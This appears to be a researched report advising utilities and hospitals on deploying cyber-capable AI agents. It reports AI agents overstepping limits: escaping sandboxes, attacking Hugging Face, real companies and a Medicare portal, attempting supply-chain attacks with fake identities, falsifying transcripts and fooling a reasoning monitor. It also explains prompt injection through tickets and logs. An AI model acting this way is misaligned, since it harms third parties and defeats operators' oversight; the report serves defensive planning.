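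Hitachi went beyond scanning. In July it announced that it was using Mythos Preview to speed up security validation for critical infrastructure, and in September it launched HMAX Cyber, a service meant to help customers keep operating. Its October statement about this work did not include a count of flaws or a measure of the time saved.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes research with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. PNNL connected Claude Sonnet 4 to a set of tools and told it to reproduce known kinds of attack against a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. PNNL estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Defenders can rerun such an attack after each change to see whether the change worked. The experiment dates from summer 2025, and newer models are more capable. However, this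 use of AI speeds up only the security test, which does not show whether a patched controller will still run the plant properly.

That second test is harder in OT partly because the equipment has to keep running. Hitachi says that infrastructure cannot tolerate prolonged downtime, which makes it difficult to take some security measures, such as shutting down to install patches. A power station may have to wait months for a planned outage to install them. Even briefly restarting a controller can leave staff unable to see or adjust the process.

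Suppliers usually have to approve changes as well. A control system often combines hardware, an operating system and control software, and the manufacturer supports only the combinations it has tested. A utility that installs an operating-system patch before the manufacturer has approved it may lose support for the system. Rules on medical devices can add another approval for hospitals. A model that writes a patch in minutes does not shorten the wait for approval, and may lengthen it because manufacturers could have many more patches to test.

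Some old devices will never get a patch. Infobae, citing the trade magazine POWER, reports that substations and grid control systems often run software written years or decades ago, before security was a priority. The manufacturer may have ended support or gone out of business, or the device may lack the memory for an update. The owner then has to replace the device or restrict what can connect to it.

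Sabin noted in October that it was unclear how the companies in Anthropic's infrastructure programme would test and deploy fixes without disrupting utilities. A bad patch can cause the same kind of outage as an attack, for example by changing the timing of a controller's messages so that another machine stops accepting them. Waiting is also risky, because another model may find the same flaw, and anyone who studies a patch can learn where the old weakness was.

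Shorter disclosure deadlines could make delayed patching more dangerous for OT. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. If the flaw is in an open-source library, its maintainers may release a fix in March and the details may appear in April, while a turbine controller that uses the library runs unpatched until an outage in October. The separate timetable for critical infrastructure could prevent this, but only if the people setting the date know the controller contains the library.

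### A growing list of known flaws

An operator that finds weaknesses faster than it repairs them builds up a list of unrepaired weaknesses that would be worth stealing. The operator and numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose a utility's model produces 400 findings a month, all of them real and different, and staff and suppliers can repair 60 a month. The backlog grows by 340 every month. After a year the utility has found 4,800 flaws, repaired 720 and left 4,080 open. If it then stopped scanning, it would need 68 months to repair the rest.

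Ranking the flaws doesn't reduce the number left unrepaired, but it changes which ones they are. Suppose staff rank each month's 400 findings by how easily an attacker could reach the flaw and how badly an attack would affect the service, and 40 are both exposed and serious. Staff can make 60 repairs a month. Without ranking, they repair 15% of every group, including only 6 of those 40. With ranking, they repair all 40 and use the other 20 repairs on serious flaws that are harder to reach.

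| Type of flaw | Found in a year | Open after a year, no ranking | Open after a year, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, serious | 480 | 408 | 0 |
| Hard to reach, serious | 1,200 | 1,020 | 960 |
| Exposed, minor | 960 | 816 | 960 |
| Hard to reach, minor | 2,160 | 1,836 | 2,160 |
| Total | 4,800 | 4,080 | 4,080 |

The benefit depends on correct ranking, and the model was weaker at this in Anthropic's open-source programme. If it put 120 findings a month in the top group when only 40 belonged there, and staff could not tell them apart, 60 repairs a month would cover half the group. On average, 20 of the 40 exposed and serious flaws would be left unrepaired each month, or 240 after a year. An engineer who spends a day correcting the ratings may therefore improve security more than another month of scanning would.

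The table also doesn't account for urgent flaws that staff cannot repair when they need to. In OT, the most urgent flaw may be in a controller that cannot be shut down until October, or that will never have a patch. Staff can still reduce its exposure by blocking a network connection or switching off a feature the plant does not use. Anthropic makes a similar argument about software in general, that removing unnecessary access to code reduces the risk from all the undiscovered flaws in it at once, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. After Anthropic reported its findings to the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-access program, they put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who has not logged in. Before doing the same with a controller, a utility must make sure that nothing in the plant relies on the connection it plans to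 close.

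## What happens when the model exceeds its instructions?

An agent with permission to change an operator's network could close such a connection itself before anyone asks whether the plant needs it. Even without an attacker or prompt injection, an agent can cause this kind of harm when its goal is loosely stated, a harmful action would serve that goal, its permissions allow the action, and nobody checks the action before it takes effect.

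Suppose a hospital tells an agent to stop malware from spreading. A human technician would know not to disconnect the patient monitors, but the agent may not know this, and disconnecting them would stop the malware. If the agent's account has permission to make the change and it takes effect immediately, the security team may first learn of the mistake from ward staff.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the harm, but it is hard to state a goal precisely enough to rule out every harmful action that would serve it. An instruction can forbid the model from touching the patient monitors but not mention the server that collects their readings. Operators therefore have to rely mostly on permissions and checks.

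Permissions limit a cyber-capable agent less reliably than they limit an ordinary program. If the software that enforces them has a flaw, the agent may be able to do things its account settings forbid. When a server refuses a connection, most programs report an error, but this agent may look for another way in. A hospital wants the agent to do this during an authorised test attack and at no other time. The hospital can only estimate what access the agent could gain beyond the permissions it was given.

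### Impossible tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", text that proves it succeeded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, and a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

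The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Stuck agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the service to leave messages for other agents and reach the internet. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages, according to OpenAI's technical report.

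METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact their report. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

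The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained the right flag by a shortcut, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but carried on. When one paused over this, another agent sent it a "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

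An operator is unlikely to see anything on this scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold. This is the company's own result, and it may not apply to a utility that builds its own agent around the model, because the utility would have to write its own instructions and software.

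Operators often give agents impossible tasks. A manager may tell an agent to patch every server by Friday when no patch exists for one of them, or to find the cause of an alert after someone has deleted the logs. The agent needs a permitted way to stop and report that it failed, and staff have to treat that report as an acceptable result.

The agents in this incident also got far beyond their original permissions. They started with a shared password for installing software and ended up as administrators of the service that supplied the software. A utility that gives an agent a similarly limited account on an internal server should therefore consider what an administrator of that server could reach.

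### Internet access for a routine purpose

AISI had a related incident later that month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. It was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

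In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It proposed the code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That percentage is a poor guide to how often the model would do so elsewhere, because the runs influenced each other. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

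Part of the cause was again a task that looked impossible. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went outside the task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. According to OpenAI's account, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

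AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An operator could easily leave the same gap. A hospital might let an agent use the internet to fetch patches and look up vulnerabilities, without considering that the agent could also send messages or upload files. It can avoid the problem by allowing connections only to the sites that supply its patches.

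AISI later tested for this behaviour in a simulation, where no real project was at risk. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's system card for Astra describes independent tests in which the model attempted such attacks and created fake identities.

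By contrast, OpenAI's own tests, as quoted by Socket, found that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to lose data, take excessive access or get around controls in realistic workplace tests.

Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI and the independent testers may have set different tasks, and a more capable model may carry out attacks that a weaker one could not. A utility can't take OpenAI's 0% as the chance that Astra will exceed its instructions on the utility's own network.

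### The wrong target

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, directly affecting three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

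All four incidents happened in exercises where the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Its instructions did not specify which systems were in scope.

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model identified the company as real but treated anything it could reach under that name as part of the exercise. It took passwords and other credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

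Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the run with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

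The third model, an internal research version, stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. Anthropic initially found this encouraging, but when the company replayed the run, the model usually continued the attack.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. It now attributes them partly to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

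Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but in most of those runs the model probably never had both an open route to a real target and a reason to take it. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario to test how models behave when they have both. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on a real network. Mythos 5.1 is one of the models operators can now get through Anthropic's verification programme.

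An operator can easily create similar confusion about targets. Two hospitals in a group may each have a server called "pharmacy-01". A utility's test copy of a control system often has the same names as the live one, because engineers want the copy to match. If an agent is attacking the copy and a route to the live system is open, it can't tell from the names where to stop. The utility should list the permitted targets by network address, state that everything else is off limits, and block the route to the live system.

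Anthropic ran these tests without the cyber safeguards in its public products. It later found that the classifiers on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it reported in July. Classifiers that block dangerous actions in tools such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three.

Those findings are less reassuring for an operator than for an ordinary customer, because an operator that applies for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red is asking the developer to loosen some of the same safeguards. The agent it then runs is more like the agents in these tests than a public chatbot is, and the operator's own controls have to compensate for the loosened safeguards.

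### An ordinary research task

An agent can also break into a system when nobody has asked it to attack anything. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending and visited a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent got around the blocks and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

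The Australian government called the impact relatively minor. The portal was an old system separate from Medicare's main services. But the agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Writing is potentially more serious than reading because it can change how a system behaves. TechRadar describes the task as part of an internal evaluation of the model's abilities. Neither article specifies which safeguards were on or how the agent got in, so it is unclear whether a model with its usual protections would have done the same.

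For an operator, the important detail is how harmless the assignment was. A hospital might carefully consider the risks of an agent that tests its defences but give little thought to one that collects figures for a report. If both agents use the same model, they have the same skills. The second agent needs limits too, especially if it can reach old internal systems that are secure only as long as nobody tries very hard to get in.

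### Has this happened inside an operator?

None of these disclosures describes an operator's own agent exceeding its instructions inside a utility, hospital or telecoms network. The Medicare case comes closest to involving an essential service, but the portal publishes statistics and is not used to treat patients. AISI wrote in its report on the July incident that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

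This is only weak evidence that operators are safe, because few of them are known to let an agent change live systems. Anthropic has also not named the organisations that its models broke into. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. More cases have come out since, all involving models from the same two developers.

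Victims often fail to notice that they have been breached. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. But the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything, and neither had the Australian government. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August and reported it by email to a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

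OpenAI also did not disclose that agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Operators should therefore not count on a developer to tell them promptly that an agent has been in their systems.

### A suspect device that the service needs

In a hypothetical example, a power company runs an agent that watches its networks for intruders and has instructions to isolate any device that shows signs of compromise. At 02:10, a server starts contacting 60 devices it has never contacted before, as an intruder exploring the network might. The cause is new monitoring software, which an engineer installed on the server the previous evening and recorded in a system the agent can't read.

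At 02:11 the agent cuts off the server that carries readings from 40 substations to the control room and commands back to them. Customers still have electricity because the controllers in the substations work by themselves. But the control room operators can no longer see whether a line is overloading or open a breaker remotely, so they have to send crews to the substations. The agent has followed its instruction exactly, and its log records a successful containment.

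How much damage it does depends on its permissions.

| What the agent can do without approval | What happens to the server | Effect on the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Read alerts and make recommendations | It stays connected while an analyst phones the control room | None |
| Isolate office computers only | It stays connected while the agent asks for approval | None |
| Isolate any device for up to 15 minutes | It loses its connection and then regains it | No readings for 15 minutes |
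| Isolate any device indefinitely | It stays cut off until staff find the cause | No readings for perhaps several hours |
| Isolate any device and change the firewall | Staff reconnect it, and the agent may cut it off again because it still looks suspicious | No readings until staff stop the agent |

The narrower permissions could leave the server connected while an intruder controlled it, giving the intruder more time to attack the substations. The 15-minute limit on isolation is a compromise, but it would reconnect a server that an intruder still controlled unless someone extended the isolation in time.

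A permission can allow more than its name suggests. Suppose the company lets the agent isolate only office computers, but also lets it edit firewall rules to block malicious websites. The server's traffic passes through the same firewall. The agent can't "isolate" the server, but it can write a rule that blocks all the server's traffic, which has the same effect. Staff who set permissions have to work out what the agent could do to the service with each one, alone or in combination with the others.

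With a cyber-capable agent, they also have to ask what enforces the limit. If the rule against touching the server exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent can misread it or conclude that it doesn't apply. If the rule is a setting on a machine that the agent administers, the agent can change it. A rule enforced by a separate device that the agent has no account on is much harder to get around, though the agents in the Hugging Face incident got past controls of this kind by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI recommends several independent controls for this reason. It also recommends least privilege, the old principle that an account should have only the rights it needs.

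### When staff have to approve too much

The power company could instead require a person to approve every change. This would protect the server if the request went to someone in the control room, who would know what the server does. A security analyst might see only an unfamiliar machine that behaves like a compromised one, and approve the change.

Human approval works much less well when there are many requests. Suppose the agent proposes 300 changes in an eight-hour shift and one analyst has to approve them, which leaves 1.6 minutes for each. Finding out what a device does and phoning its owner takes 10 minutes, so the analyst can properly check only 48 changes, or 16% of the total. If three of the 300 would disrupt the service and nothing on the screen distinguishes them, the analyst will properly check fewer than one of the three on average. Changes that aren't properly checked either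 go through after a glance or wait in a queue while a possible intruder carries on.

A second analyst would raise the share to 32%. The company would gain more by requiring fewer approvals. It could let the agent act alone on office computers, where staff can easily undo a mistake, and require approval only for devices the service depends on. If that left 30 requests in a shift, checking them properly would take five hours and cover all three dangerous changes.

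This only works if the list of important devices is right. The company's records might list the server in the example as an ordinary office machine, in which case nobody would check it under the new arrangement. The company therefore has to correct its records before it reduces the number of approvals.

Another model can do some of the checking. OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions and, if one is risky, blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI tested.

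An agent's explanation of what it is doing can mislead any reviewer, human or automated. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. An analyst who reads "isolating compromised server" could likewise accept the agent's explanation when it is wrong.

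The record of an agent's actions may be unreliable too. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked out how to make it look as though they had run a different command, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors used. Approval requests should therefore show the actual command and the device it affects, taken from a log that the agent cannot edit.

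People can make the wrong decision even with good information. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning on its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym tests and found that the agents were using the software service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity may have seemed less alarming because they had found a legitimate source for it. Staff at a utility could easily react the same way to strange traffic from their own security agent, because they expect it to run scans.

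Human review did work in the AISI incident. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was reviewing a single proposal for a familiar project and could safely reject it. In the power company's case, refusing is also risky, because the server might really be compromised.

The company also has to decide what happens when the agent asks to disconnect a device at night and nobody answers. If the request expires, a compromised server may stay connected until morning, but if the agent goes ahead after ten minutes, the control room loses its readings whenever the person on duty is too busy to answer. The safer choice depends on the device, so the company has to make it in advance for each important device, with the people who run the service.

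## How could an attacker exploit the operator's use of the model?

The power company's agent cut off its server by mistake. An attacker who could influence what the agent reads might make it do the same thing deliberately. An attacker might also log in to the model with someone else's account, or steal information the operator has given it. Researchers have demonstrated manipulating an agent through what it reads in many tests, and outsiders have used a restricted model without permission. There seems to be no public case of such attacks harming an essential service.

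### Instructions hidden in tickets and logs

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's rules, the analyst's question and the material to examine as one stream of text, and has to infer which parts to follow. Developers train models to put the operator's rules first, but the training doesn't always work.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort support tickets. Someone submits a ticket about a slow printer and adds a sentence claiming that the IT department has fixed the fault and that the assistant should close the ticket. The agent passes the ticket to the model along with its own instructions. If the model follows the instruction in the ticket or treats the claim as true, the agent closes the ticket, the printer stays slow, and the analyst's daily summary lists the ticket as resolved.

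An attacker can get text into logs even more easily than into tickets, because a server records much of what visitors send it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a request carrying an attack can also include text meant to make a security assistant overlook the attack.

An attacker might hide an intrusion by manipulating an assistant that can only give advice. If the operator uses an agent with wide permissions, the attacker could also get it to change a firewall or delete records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries, calls this the "confused deputy" pattern, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted agent to use its greater rights for them. In one of its scenarios, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also tidy up the firewall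 logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account has permission to, although the insider has no authority to request it. The records show such actions under the agent's own name, so they look legitimate.

### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

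The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A real outsider would usually have neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But a network company's agent may read thousands of log entries a day, and an attacker can write many of them. Choosing an unusual model wouldn't offer much protection, because the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 in the researchers' follow-up set also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

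*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which injections through outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Success rates in the later competition were much lower, but the new scenarios and the requirement to hide the attack may explain part of the difference.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic itself reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete solution.

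An attacker's success rate depends on the setting and the number of attempts, so a single percentage can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. For single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, safeguards cut the success rate proportionally more, from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat.

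Unlike those tests, Pandey and Bhujang's was about security work, though it used synthetic logs and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Averaged over every type of attack and task, injections succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest one. Summarising the logs was the most vulnerable task. Without defences, injections succeeded 38% of the time there, compared with 21% when the model only had to label each entry. Misled summaries usually left the attack out or described it mildly, and seldom called it harmless outright, so software that checks only for wrong labels would miss most of these failures.

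### Checking permission outside the model

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that chose how to respond to simulated network problems, such as lost traffic. Their tools could read logs, open tickets or change a device's configuration. The attacker could write in tickets, alerts and logs but couldn't alter the official record of approved changes. The study used three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, and compared several defences over 240 attacks.

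| Defence | Attacks that led to an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety rules in the agent's instructions | 25.6% |
| Repeated reminders of the rules | 21.7% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 18.3% |
| Review by a second model call that doesn't see the outside text | 10.0% |
| Ban on the tool that changes configurations | 5.0% |
| Check against the official approval record | 0% |

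The ban also blocked every legitimate change in the benchmark, while the check against the record let all of them through. Before the agent could make a major change, the check looked up whether someone had approved that change for that device at that time, regardless of any claim of approval in the ticket.

The perfect score is partly due to the design of the check, which refuses any major change without a record, however badly an injection has misled the model. For the same reason, this result should carry over to stronger models better than the others in the table. Like any limit on a cyber-capable agent, the check has to run outside the agent's control.

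Requiring staff to approve an agent's actions is the main countermeasure to prompt injection, but it takes time. Staff have to record each approval accurately, in a form that software can read. An agent that finds an intruder has to wait for approval, unless staff have approved the action in advance. ASD's ACSC and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An operator that followed this advice would give up most of the automated response that makes a cyber-capable agent attractive.

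Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of injection against commercial products. Injection against a restricted model inside a utility, hospital or network company is still only plausible, as far as the public record shows.

### Using someone else's login

An attacker with a stolen login can use the model directly. The login is more useful to them if it comes with reduced safeguards. Daybreak Red, for example, gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completes advanced requests that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always refuses. An attacker with a hospital's stolen Red login could use GPT-5.6-Cyber against any target, and the activity would appear under the hospital's name.

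An attacker could also steal the keys that an agent uses inside the operator's network, and so gain the agent's permissions without having to mislead the model. ASD's ACSC warns that organisations make this easier when they leave keys unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly.

Unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April, citing documents and one unnamed person. The users belonged to a private online forum, and one worked for a contractor to Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used that member's credentials.

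The group also had help from data stolen earlier from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The data revealed Anthropic's naming habits, which the group used to guess where the model was online. Mercor's attackers had got in through a compromised open-source tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

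The group used Mythos regularly for tasks such as building simple websites, but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the group kept to harmless tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice it. If so, the absence of attacks is better evidence of the group's caution than of Anthropic's ability to stop an attack.

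Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating possible access through a third-party vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The next day, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access. The investigation's outcome doesn't appear to be public.

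The vendor worked for Anthropic, not for an operator. The login and key rules that Anthropic now publishes apply to its customers, so they wouldn't necessarily have stopped this group. But operators also use contractors, and a hospital that hires a firm to test its defences depends on that firm to guard its login.

Some recent misuse of AI models has involved credentials stolen or misappropriated from enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from early September. Anthropic gave no count and didn't say whether any of the affected accounts belonged to an operator or had reduced safeguards.

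The main countermeasures are logins that are hard to steal and keys that expire quickly. Under Anthropic's rule that customers replace keys at least every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average, compared with six months for a key replaced once a year. Weekly replacement requires reliable software, because an agent stops working if its key expires unexpectedly. Replacing a key also doesn't help if the thief can still read the place where the operator stores the new one.

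Operators and developers also have to watch for unusual use. Anthropic argues that it can't detect the most sophisticated misuse by checking each request separately and then discarding it, because an attacker may spread the work over many sessions and accounts. It therefore wants to keep requests long enough to compare them. That makes a stolen login easier to spot but also creates another copy of the operator's information.

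### What leaves the premises

When a model on someone else's servers examines a file, its contents leave the operator's premises. An agent may send more than its users realise, because the output of each command goes back to the model so it can choose the next step. A search through a server's settings could send device names, network addresses and a password left in a script. The model's answers are also sensitive because they describe the flaws it has found.

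CISA and its partners consider several kinds of information highly valuable to attackers, including network diagrams, equipment inventories, safety information and logic diagrams, which show the rules a control system follows. Such information stays valuable for a long time because a substation may keep the same layout for decades, whereas staff can change a leaked password in minutes. Even temporary readings of voltage or pressure can reveal how a plant behaves.

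The agencies advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by an outside party. This advice is hard to follow when using a model to look for flaws, because the model needs the source code and configurations. An operator can limit what it shares by sending only the files under examination and replacing real device names with invented ones. The model then has less information about where the software runs, which may worsen its severity ratings, already the weaker part of its work.

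Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read this data. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

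The operator's choice of hosting determines who holds this copy. The last row of the table is an alternative to using a restricted model.

| Hosting | Where the retained copy sits | Whose breach could expose it | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic, or its own platform on Amazon's cloud | With Anthropic | Anthropic's | Less control over the copy |
| Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform | With the cloud provider | The cloud provider's | Setting up retention there |
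| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer-held storage | In the operator's own cloud account | The operator's account or its cloud provider's | Storage fees and staff to handle alerts |
| An open-weight model on the operator's own machines | On the premises | The operator's | Hardware, upkeep and probably a less capable model |

Anthropic created the third option after customers objected to the retention rule, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without retaining prompts and outputs. Hospitals may face a further restriction, because Anthropic says US customers that use its services for health data under a special agreement have to check which configurations allow these models at all.

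Customer-held storage is the main countermeasure here. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but the operator pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. The operator can also have alerts about possible misuse go to its own staff, with no review by people at Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. If a small utility has nobody on duty at the weekend, a warning about a stolen login may wait until Monday. The model still runs on outside servers, so the option changes who keeps the data but doesn't stop it from leaving the operator's systems.

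Developers are also targets. In October, outside researchers used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), a summary on a news aggregator, relays Anthropic's account that the researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and internal messages, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights (the model's parameters). Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity, and the company closed off the access the same day. Stealing an operator's prompts from a developer therefore remains plausible but has not been demonstrated. Sales records and meeting notes could still reveal which operators use a model and for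 what.

If a flaw stays open for a year, deleting the developer's copy of the scan results after 30 days does little to protect the operator. The operator's own copies, in its ticket system and staff email, probably last longest, along with those held by any contractor that ran the scan. A contractor that serves 40 utilities may hold a list of unrepaired flaws for each one. An operator can encrypt its list, show each engineer only the relevant part and require contractors to delete their copies. Limiting what engineers see slows repairs, because an engineer who sees only part of the list may not notice that one change would fix several flaws.

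The operator should also keep the list away from any agent that reads text from outsiders, since an attacker could insert an instruction in that text telling the agent to send on whatever it has read. Keeping the list away from these agents requires separate agents with separate accounts. The agent that sorts incoming alerts then can't check which servers have open flaws, even though that information would help it tell serious alerts from trivial ones.

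## What happens to the service if the model is wrong, slow or withdrawn?

The agent that sorts alerts will misclassify some of them even when no attacker has tampered with the text. It may also answer too slowly to be useful, behave differently after an update, or become unavailable overnight if its developer or a government withdraws it. Whether patients or electricity customers notice depends on what the operator has set up to take over.

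### Wrong answers and inconsistent ones

A language model can describe a nonexistent flaw as convincingly as a real one. In Anthropic's open-source programme, about one in ten of the reviewed findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were false positives. An agent that acts on a false positive may disconnect a machine that has nothing wrong with it.

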